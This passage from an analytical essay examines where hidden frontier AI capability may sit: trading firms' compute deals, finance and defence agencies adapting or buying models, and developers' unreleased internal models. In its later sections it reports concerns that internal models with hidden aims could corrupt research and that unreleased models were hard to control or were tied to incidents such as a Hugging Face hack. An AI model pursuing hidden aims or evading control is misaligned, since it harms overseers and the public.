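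Bloomberg then reported that Jane Street was discussing building its own new data centres, with 100 to 200 megawatts of capacity. That much power could run roughly 50,000 to 140,000 chips, depending on their type. Wallstreetcn's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg report, describes the talks as early, with no site or final size agreed. Minsky has said that many of the firm's new ideas and experiments have to wait for computing power, and that no single data centre can get enough electricity for everything the firm wants to do.

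The largest contract came in September, when Jane Street committed about $13 billion over five years to Crusoe, another AI cloud provider, according to The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe*. The figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and neither company has confirmed it. The type of chip, the sites and the delivery dates are unknown.

The Next Web says that Jane Street has now contracted more AI compute than most model developers ever will. That may well be true, because most model developers are small, but the leading ones spend far more. The Crusoe contract averages $2.6 billion a year, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If Jane Street does get hundreds of thousands of new chips, however, its compute will be closer to theirs. 250,000 GB200s would match all the compute that SpaceXAI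 was using at the end of 2025.

Hudson River Trading, a New York firm that trades its own capital, is taking a similar approach. *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership with CoreWeave for Advanced AI Infrastructure* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the firm became a CoreWeave customer in March 2026 and signed a larger contract in August, worth several billion dollars over several years. Citadel Securities, a market maker, relies on Google instead. According to McMurray, Bloomberg reported in October that Citadel Securities had greatly increased its use of Google's TPU chips. The firm told Bloomberg that the chips were four times as powerful as GPUs and 30 per cent cheaper, but did not specify which GPUs it meant.

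Big hedge funds have been slower to build. Qube Research & Technologies will have a data centre in Iceland, but Butcher could not establish what most of the others were planning. One obstacle is the way some of them pay their staff. A multi-manager fund divides its capital among many small teams, pays each team's managers from that team's profits after expenses, and passes other costs on to clients. A technologist with long experience of such funds asked Butcher how a fund could charge managers for a data centre when they might leave before they could use it. If pay structures do hold these funds back, the most likely candidates to train a private frontier model are a few firms that trade with their own money.

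### Publicity and recruitment

Jane Street has been less secretive about its chips than its reputation suggests. After it signed the CoreWeave contract, it asked CoreWeave to announce the deal in a press release. Brannin McBee, a co-founder of CoreWeave, told the Wall Street Journal that the request was a surprise. He thought it was a clever way to show job candidates that they would have plenty of computing power. According to the newspaper's profile, *Secretive Wall Street powerhouse Jane Street seizes the AI spotlight* (2026), the firm also wants the publicity so that AI companies know it has money to invest in them.

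Trading firms and AI developers compete intensely for staff. New machine-learning PhDs can earn $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year at a trading firm, and sometimes $800,000, according to recruiters' estimates in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*. AI developers can offer shares that may rise in value, and more public recognition. Hudson River Trading, XTX and Optiver, a Dutch market maker, have set up AI laboratories. Qube sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and the French fund CFM runs a laboratory where staff can do long-term academic research without having to produce trading ideas straight away.

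People also move between AI labs and trading firms. Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI, and researchers from the hedge fund Two Sigma have joined Anthropic. Scientists from Google DeepMind have gone the other way, to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. The skills evidently transfer, which supports the view that a trading firm could train a frontier model if it chose to. But scientists who value public recognition may be reluctant to join a project they can never discuss, and those who leave take their knowledge of it with them.

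### What the firms say they train

The firms' public statements are about price prediction. Jane Street explained its CoreWeave contract by referring to "training large, complex models on massive volumes of noisy data". Market data are noisy because most price movements are random and hide the few patterns a trader could use. Minsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the firm's models are meant to "predict a fair value for a thing". People familiar with Jane Street's data-centre plans told Bloomberg that the firm would use the new capacity to train internal models for tasks such as forecasting asset prices. Hudson River Trading's August contract was for trading research and machine-learning models.

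A price model can be large, but larger models are slower. Some of Jane Street's fastest strategies must react to new information within 100 nanoseconds. A large model takes far longer than that to produce a forecast, which may be more accurate than a small model's but useless because the price has already moved. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading described a large part of the job as looking for the best trade-off between speed and accuracy.

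Large models are easier to use in slower trading, because a delay of several seconds would not matter in a trade that lasts days or weeks. Hudson River Trading made its name with very fast trades but now holds more of its positions for days or even weeks, according to Bloomberg's *More Risk, Less Speed* (2025). Jane Street also holds some positions for weeks.

Some trade journalists go further and write that these firms train large language models (LLMs). McMurray writes that trading firms use their GPUs to train "proprietary LLMs", but quotes no firm as saying so. A Blockworks columnist describes Jane Street's two data centres, one of them still being planned, as exclusively training new LLMs, but Minsky's quoted remarks in the column are about estimating what things are worth.

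The closest thing to first-hand support is Khoury's remark that "LLMs are good at predicting one minute out" but too slow to make money from it. Khoury may mean a language model that reads news and company reports. But engineers sometimes use "LLM" loosely, so Khoury may also mean a price predictor with the same transformer design, which reads a sequence of trades and orders instead of words.

Minsky has also called trading "AGI complete", meaning that progress on any unsolved problem in general AI could help a trader predict prices. This might give a firm a reason to want a general model, but Minsky was not announcing that Jane Street is training one. Max Hjelm, who is in charge of revenue at CoreWeave, told reporters that "Jane Street operates like a frontier lab", but he was speaking as the seller in a $6 billion deal. The comparison fairly describes the firm's chips and research staff,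 but it is not evidence that the firm's models can do what a frontier model does.

A trading firm that had secretly trained a general model would probably still say publicly that it used its chips to predict prices, and that could even be true. But predicting prices from data sets as large as the ones these firms describe is enough to explain why they want more chips.

Jane Street has also profited from frontier AI without training it. In 2024 it bought nearly $100 million of Anthropic shares from the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. The Chinese technology writer 桦林舞王 (2026), in *美国版"幻方量化"，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic 爆赚50倍*, calls the firm an American High-Flyer that invested instead of building a DeepSeek, and calculates that the stake's value had grown more than fiftyfold by June 2026. 桦林舞王 argues that the investment also helps Jane Street's trading, because stronger models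 from Anthropic improve the firm's own systems. But Jane Street could have got that benefit by paying to use the models, without buying shares.

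## The view that finance and defence will buy and adapt models instead

A secretive organisation can pay a leading developer for access to a frontier model, have a copy installed on its own secure network, or download an open-weight model and fine-tune it. On this view, most banks, funds, contractors and ministries will do one of these things rather than train their own model, which would cost far more and probably be worse.

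The leading developers spread the cost of their research over very many customers and release better models every few months. An outsider would have to keep training new models to keep up, and a single frontier training run probably costs billions of dollars. The US Defense Department's first contracts with four frontier developers were capped at $200 million each, according to its AI office (CDAO, 2025). The comparison is rough because those contracts paid for prototypes, not unlimited use.

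Buying has drawbacks. The supplier sets conditions and can withdraw the model, and a customer's rivals can usually rent the same one. Governments can also cut off access. Lawfare reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Customers can keep any open-weight model they have downloaded, but the best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier.

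The argument applies only to general-purpose models. Trading firms are buying tens of thousands of chips largely to predict prices, and they can't rent a rival's best prediction model.

### BloombergGPT

In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. About half of the training text came from Bloomberg's own archive of financial documents and the rest from general sources. In Bloomberg's tests the model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks and roughly matched them on general ones.

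OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues, some of them at the bank JPMorgan Chase, compared it with BloombergGPT in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On a test of linked questions about the figures in company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76 per cent correctly and BloombergGPT about 43 per cent, although OpenAI had not built GPT-4 for finance.

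BloombergGPT, which people often cite as proof that a financial firm shouldn't train its own model, used less than a hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. It processed 569 billion tokens in training, which works out at about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Private financial data did not make up for that difference, but a firm that matched OpenAI's compute might have done much better.

### Bridgewater's tests

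Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, has more recent evidence on adapting a model. It wants to build an "artificial investor" that matches its human experts at everything they do. Its June 2026 paper, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, covers one of the simplest parts of that work, deciding what is worth reading.

The researchers chose six tasks. Three required the model to judge whether a document was relevant, for example whether a central bank paper gave a clue about future interest rates. The other three required it to separate new analysis from boilerplate in reports and emails. A model scored a point when its answer matched the one Bridgewater's investors had given.

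Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT did poorly when the prompt only stated the task. They improved a lot when Bridgewater's experts wrote detailed instructions, but none reached the 80 per cent investors wanted before relying on a system. Bridgewater attributes this to experts being unable to put all their judgement into words. The researchers therefore took Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on labelled examples.

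| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B before further training | 44.8% |
| Frontier models, simple instructions | About 50% |
| Qwen3-235B after standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Best frontier model, expert-written instructions | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B after Bridgewater's full method | 84.7% |

Thinking Machines, the AI company whose training service Bridgewater used, published a version of the study under the same title that includes scores for the untuned model and for standard reinforcement learning. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the best frontier model. The tuned model made about 30 per cent fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5, and Bridgewater says it costs less than a thirteenth as much per task to run as a frontier model.

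Good labels were essential, but Bridgewater first bought labels from people who were not investment experts, and many were wrong. Having its own experts check every label would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a model on the bought labels and looked for examples where the model's answer still differed from the label. The experts checked only these examples, which were either hard or wrongly labelled.

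The training method also mattered. The researchers alternated between tasks, one batch at a time, and penalised the model for drifting too far from its best earlier version. When they mixed the tasks within each batch, accuracy fell to 72.2 per cent, below that of the best frontier model. A firm therefore needs capable machine-learning staff to get this result, but not its own cluster of chips, because Thinking Machines supplied the computing.

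The test favours Bridgewater's model in some ways. Bridgewater picked the tasks and its own investors decided which answers were right, so a model trained on their judgements had an advantage that prompting could not fully provide. The frontier models received better prompts but no further training. The study is good evidence that tuning beats prompting on these tasks, but not that an open-weight model is a better starting point than a frontier one. Thinking Machines also benefits commercially from a result that favours custom training.

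Even so, the result supports the case for adapting over building. Bridgewater's rivals can download the same Qwen model but not the labels from Bridgewater's experts, so Bridgewater has something they can't rent. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) makes the broader point that reinforcement learning on answers a computer can check can lift a model above much larger ones in a specialised field. But a model that is better at sorting financial documents isn't better at writing software or planning research. A fund would still want a frontier model for those jobs. Bridgewater also hasn't reported how well its approach works on the harder parts of an investor's job.

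### How the Pentagon lost its main supplier

The US Defense Department could afford to build its own training system. Even one that cost $40 billion would take only about 4 per cent of its annual budget of nearly a trillion dollars. But as far as is publicly known, in 2026 it has been buying models from more and more suppliers.

Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models approved for the department's classified networks until early 2026. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) traces this to a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud computers that Claude needed. In July 2025 the department signed the $200 million contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

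These contracts covered much more than access to software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the site obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to brief officials on how their models performed and what future models might do. In return, they could receive data sets for testing models on military tasks, and briefings on missions and threats. In all four contracts, the parties anticipated "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for uses such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity.

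The department broke with Anthropic because the company wanted the next contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed in February, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws and ordered its staff to stop using the company's products. A federal judge in California ruled against the department on one of them in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation under the other in September, as The Next Web reported.

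OpenAI, Google and xAI soon agreed to supply models for classified networks. On 1 May the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection.

Reflection differs from the other companies. In a July letter to the defence secretary, the US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked why the department had chosen a company that had yet to release a model publicly. The announcement does not specify what each company would provide, but if Reflection supplied a model at that stage, the armed forces were using one that outsiders could not test.

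In September, Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the work on Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines battlefield intelligence and helps commanders select targets, had moved months earlier.

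Michael had an interest in showing that the break did no harm, and some outsiders doubt that it went smoothly. Toh and Mullins (2026) argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear in October whether the department had found an adequate replacement. However, the two dated reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude are from March, six months before Michael gave the 90 per cent figure.

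Michael told the reporters that it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whoever made it, because its maker might fall behind. The remedy was to have several suppliers. This is strong evidence for the buying view, because losing a supplier in a dispute over control is the sort of event that might push a rich organisation to build its own model. But it is evidence only about what the department does in public. The department could also be running a classified training programme, though it would then be paying for much the same capability twice.

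Toh and Mullins do want the government to rebuild some capacity of its own. They note that the armed forces mostly rent their AI and so have little control over the models and data behind decisions about the use of force. But they focus on the systems that hold and organise military data, and they accept that the government will keep buying commercial technology.

### Military versions of ChatGPT and Grok

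The department has a separate website for everyday office work, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. It had 1.3 million users by May and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok joined it on 31 August. All three are approved for sensitive but unclassified information (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

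The department describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", but ordinary users would recognise its listed features, such as chat, file uploads and custom assistants. Nothing in the announcement indicates that the underlying model is more capable than the commercial one.

Some staff find these tools worse than what they can buy for themselves. One official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software, use it inside an email inbox or build agents with it. The department announced in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, so the restrictions may vary between staff, or the official and the department may mean different things by "agent". The complaint is mostly about the systems around the model, and a department that trained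 its own model would still have to connect it to the same networks under the same security rules.

The military may also want models that behave differently from the public ones. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in the released contract documents that called for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the clause comes from a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The clause is reliable evidence that the department asked for such a model, but not that it received one.

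The department also seems to need more computers to run all these models. In July it was in talks with SpaceX about data-centre capacity to run them, according to *SpaceX in Negotiations With DOW Over AI Computing Capacity* (Edwards, 2026).

### Training on classified data

The usual way to use a commercial model with secret documents is retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks a question, software searches a secure library for relevant documents and passes them to the model along with the question. The model is not trained on the documents, so its weights do not change, and the system can delete the whole exchange afterwards. An analyst who works on Iraq gets a library of only Iraq documents, so the model can't reveal anything about spies in China.

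In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the plan, as described by an unnamed US defence official. The training would take place in data centres accredited for secret work, using a copy of a commercial model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

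Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants. The resulting models would be for military use only. The department would have to keep their weights secret as well as the training data, since a model can reproduce parts of that data. It would probably classify the test results too, because they would show an adversary what the model could and couldn't do.

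By early December neither the Pentagon nor any supplier had publicly confirmed that the training had begun. The contracts obtained by The Intercept don't make clear whether it had. "Refinement" could mean training on military data, or that officials report problems and the company fixes them in its next model. The government also blacked out the descriptions of work it later added to the contracts.

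The department has a good reason to hesitate. Intelligence agencies limit each secret to people who need it for their work, and a model trained on everything would undo this. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German, "Feed it enough, it knows too much." Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at OpenAI and Google, raised a similar concern about sharing one model across the whole department. Training a separate copy for each group of people with the same clearance would reduce the problem, but each copy would contain less information and somebody would have to maintain them all.

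If the plan goes ahead, the armed forces will have models with undisclosed capabilities without a new frontier developer having appeared. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch, so outsiders could not detect it by looking for an unexplained frontier-scale data centre. They would still have a rough idea of such a model's general abilities, which would probably be close to those of the commercial model it came from, but would not know how much it had improved at military tasks or whether the training had also removed its refusals.

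### Contractors, laboratories and foreign militaries

Defence contractors have mostly followed the same course. Meta announced in November 2024 that Lockheed Martin, the largest of them, had put Meta's open-weight Llama models into its internal AI system for uses including writing code and analysing data. A year later Lockheed Martin and Google announced that they would add Gemini, running on computers at Lockheed Martin's own sites with no connection to the internet. Palantir similarly supplies the armed forces with its own platform, Maven, but the language models in it come from companies such as OpenAI.

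The clearest exceptions are US Department of Energy laboratories. In 2023, researchers at Oak Ridge trained FORGE, a family of language models, from scratch on scientific articles. The largest had 26 billion parameters and needed roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run. Argonne has trained scientific language models under the name AuroraGPT.

The laboratories may soon be able to do much more. In October 2025 the Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200. Nesov's estimate of a frontier training system for 2025 has the same number of chips. No trading firm or contractor has announced a single machine of that size. But Argonne is a civilian laboratory that publishes its research, and many scientific projects will compete for time on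 the machine. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons and has more to keep secret, turned to an outside developer instead. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer there.

Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, is closer to being a secret frontier developer. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that it was building a language model from intercepted Arabic conversations. The unit wanted a model that understood spoken dialects, which commercial models handled badly. The collection reportedly held about 100 billion words, around a hundredth of the text DeepSeek used for V3. The model was probably a specialist tool far from the frontier, even if the unit trained it entirely from scratch. But the case shows that an intelligence agency will do its own training when no supplier has what it needs, and that journalists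 may find out.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an American model, fine-tuning an early version of Meta's Llama to answer military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce that once anyone could download the weights.

The known models from these projects are either far smaller than frontier models or adapted from another developer's model, though this leaves out any project that stayed secret.

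### What the Pentagon no longer publishes

Military AI work can be hard to follow even when the supplier is a well-known company. The Pentagon often pays for AI through "other transaction agreements", including its 2025 contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements are exempt from many of the usual government purchasing rules. Jack Poulson, who investigates military contracts, points out that they do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the main public website for federal spending. He also found that the administration was phasing out anonymous access to another database that had been the main public source on military AI contracts.

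In November the department's AI office removed more information when it redesigned its website. The department had renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order that federal agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the new site lists only the office's head and deputy, and omits details of its structure and current priorities that earlier versions included. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven programme.

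Some of this may be ordinary disorder after a reorganisation. A source told Vincent that Maven's previous director had left the role and that several other senior posts were vacant. The department said existing programmes would continue without interruption. The missing names leave journalists and members of Congress with fewer people to ask about a secret model, though they are not evidence that one exists. Warren complained in her July letter that the department had given almost no details of its agreements with the eight suppliers, and asked for the full text of each contract.

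## The view that the leading developers hold most of the hidden capability

On the fourth view, most of the capability that outsiders don't know about is in models that the Pentagon's AI suppliers have not sold to anyone. A trading firm or a ministry would have to decide to train a frontier model, find the chips and engineers, and keep the project quiet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind routinely have undisclosed models, because their staff test and use each new model before customers do. They may also decide never to release some of them.

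Nobody doubts that these companies have internal models, but outsiders don't know how good those models are or whether the gap between them and the public ones is growing.

### Why a developer keeps a model to itself

The most ordinary reason for holding a model back is testing. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) write that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release, while staff checked their safety and refined them. Delaney and Acharya approve of this, but they expect companies to hold models back for a commercial reason too. A model that can do the work of a good engineer helps whoever has it to build the next model, so selling access gives rivals the same help. Google already had a coding assistant, Gemini for Google, that it had trained on its private data and offered only to employees.

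Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made a similar argument in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors*. AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest resources, so a model that does part of their work may be worth more to the company if it is used internally than if it is sold. Apollo concluded that the most advanced systems would exist inside companies first, "and maybe exclusively". Its main worries were that a model with hidden aims might corrupt the research it was helping with, and that a company might gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed.

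Even when a company has released a model, its staff may be using a more capable form of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because the developer has not trained them to refuse. Internal models may also have abilities that customers don't see when they use the public version through a chat window, such as reading the company's private code, running programs on its servers and starting training runs.

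A secretive organisation could also get a frontier model without training one, by stealing a developer's internal model. Delaney and Acharya pointed out that a thief who waits for a public release will always be months behind, so the unreleased models are the ones worth stealing. They doubted that the companies could stop a determined government. Google had said that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, where the fifth is enough to resist the world's best attackers. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. The number gives some idea of how much a developer keeps internal, though many of the 52 may have been versions of the same few systems.

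Both reports propose ways for governments to learn more about internal models without necessarily informing the public. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require developers to report on their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them. They also want the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to examine models earlier in development, and security agencies to share what they know about foreign hackers. Apollo's proposals are more about how a company runs itself, and include rules on who may use an internal model and for what, a body inside the company to oversee that use, and disclosure of the most important facts to selected officials.

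Delaney and Acharya see one advantage in the delay before release, which they call an "adaptation buffer". Security firms could use a new model during this period to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get anything as good.

### Evidence from 2026

When Delaney and Acharya wrote their article, the main public example of a strong internal model was the one OpenAI had tested on Mathematical Olympiad problems. Much more evidence has since appeared. For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be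 released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

Mills's sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Employees who think a model is dangerous may also be the most willing to talk to a journalist. But neither company disputed the account in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had released its newest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, only two weeks before the article appeared, so the gap may have existed even just after a release, when it should be smallest.

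Some of the capability is easier to verify. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Anyone with the training can check a proof without access to the model, so these results are evidence of what the models could do. They show less about the models' other abilities.

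The public has also learned of internal models by accident. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement disclosing a discovery they had kept secret. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", each company's researchers had independently discovered that some of the cryptography used to secure the internet is weaker than people had thought. The problem lies in the mathematics itself and would affect any program that uses it, so no simple patch will fix it. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different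 mathematics.

The two companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't judge how hard the problem was or how long the companies had known. There are still good reasons to take the statement seriously. Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, and they would be unlikely to do that much work just for show. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

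This is the clearest known case of a capability that would be extremely valuable to an intelligence agency and existed for a time only inside AI companies and the government offices they had told. Two companies reached it separately, which suggests that it was not unique. A third developer with similar models might find the same weaknesses and tell nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI allude to this when they note that "American labs are not the only research labs".

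The case doesn't rule out that a secretive organisation found these weaknesses first. They have always existed, and codebreaking agencies employ many mathematicians to look for weaknesses of this kind. An agency that found them years ago, with or without AI, would have had good reason to keep quiet. No public evidence suggests that any agency found them.

### Restricted release

Some models are only partly public. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos for work that those safeguards would obstruct.

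People who test only Fable will therefore underestimate what the model can do in those two fields. This is mild concealment, because Anthropic has announced that Mythos exists and many outside organisations can try it. But a company with approved access can do things its competitors can't, without training its own model. The arrangement resembles the buffer that Delaney and Acharya proposed, although access depends on the type of work as well as on being early.

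Restrictions of this kind may become more common. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A safeguard on a public model hides some of its ability from customers, but the developer can still study a version without the safeguard.

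### How long models stay internal

The time between finishing a model and releasing it is publicly known in only a few cases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. The Olympiad model was still some months from release when Delaney and Acharya wrote about it in August 2025.

Recent dates are less complete. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the company's newest frontier model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*). On 13 October he announced that developers, businesses and consumers could use it. Google must have had a working model by the first announcement, so it held the model for at least 13 days before release. The full period is unknown because Google has not published the date on which training ended.

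Internal models may not have a clear completion date, so it may be impossible to say exactly how old the best one is. Kwon and Casper note that a company can keep adjusting a system that only its own staff use, whereas customers need stable versions. These cases show that gaps of months have occurred, but they are too few and too varied to show whether the usual gap has grown or shrunk since 2022.

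### Whether the gap will widen

The gap between the best internal model and the best public one depends on how long a developer waits before release and how fast its models are improving. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has lately risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a developer that holds each model for six months will be about 7 points ahead of what the public can use. If it waits a year instead, or if progress becomes twice as fast, the lead will be about 14 points.

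Delaney and Acharya expect the gap to widen because a developer uses its best internal model to write code, design experiments and generate training data, which speeds up work on the next model. That next model is more useful for research, and the developer has more reason to keep it from competitors. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of public release because what a company does with its internal models this year affects which public models exist next year.

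The companies intend to use models this way. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", and report that he said AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed figures on whether any of this makes research faster. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. Six weeks later, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*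 (2026). The term usually means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones.

The code figures in the safety report seem to support Kavukcuoglu only in part. AI writes over 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. But about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

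AI can write most of the code without making research much faster, because programming is only part of the job. If programming takes up 40 per cent of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project finishes about 1.7 times as fast. The gain is smaller if people still have to guide most of the changes. Much of the remaining time goes on waiting for experiments to run, and faster programming doesn't provide more chips to run them on.

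Kavukcuoglu's remark and the safety report may both be accurate. AI could be contributing a lot to Google's progress while the overall pace stays about the same, for example because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Decrypt reported that Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, though that is a short time for a large shift.

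Each statement also served the interests of whoever made it. A laboratory chief who is competing for customers and staff has reason to describe progress as self-reinforcing. Google had reason not to report rapid acceleration, because that finding in a safety report might have obliged it to take extra precautions. The report deserves more weight because it describes how the work is done and gives figures that Google can later be held to, but those figures cover only one company up to about September. Mills's sources described recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic that had shocked researchers there, and neither company has published a comparable assessment of the models involved.

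A modest acceleration would not widen the gap much. If AI progressed 20 per cent faster, a developer that waited six months to release its models would be 8.4 points ahead of its public models instead of 7. At the present pace, waiting a year would put it 14 points ahead. For now, decisions about release probably affect the gap more than the feedback from AI research does.

OpenAI's new safety requirements could lengthen the wait, and so could the doubts among employees at both companies, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. A single average could also miss the most important kind of gap. The cryptographic weaknesses would matter even if the models that found them were only a few points ahead overall.

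### Why developers still release their models

A developer that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue that pays for the next one. Anthropic relies on future sales to support its borrowing, and it is now a listed company whose shareholders can sell if growth slows. Google and Meta could wait longer because advertising covers much of their costs, but an unreleased model would not win them customers from OpenAI.

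Competitors also limit how long a developer can hold back better models. The best open-weight models are some months behind the public frontier. If the leading developers stopped releasing better models, anyone could soon download open-weight models about as good as the ones they were selling. But competitors learn partly from the models that leaders release, so they would probably progress more slowly without new ones, which would let the leaders hold back for longer.

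These pressures require a company to sell something better than its rivals sell, but not necessarily its best model. If every leading developer found its newest models too hard to control, all of them could hold back by a similar amount without losing customers to one another. This arrangement would be fragile, because the first company to release would gain a great deal. Some of Mills's sources also think a company could earn money without a general release by keeping the model in-house and selling products built on it for particular fields, such as science, mathematics and business. Outsiders would then see some of what the model could do, but they could not test the rest.

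Another reply to this view is that the leading developers are much more open than any trading firm or military. Google's report on Argon is 217 pages long, and no trading firm is known to have published anything similar about its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside assessors work inside their companies, and laws in California and New York require developers to tell regulators about risks from internal use.

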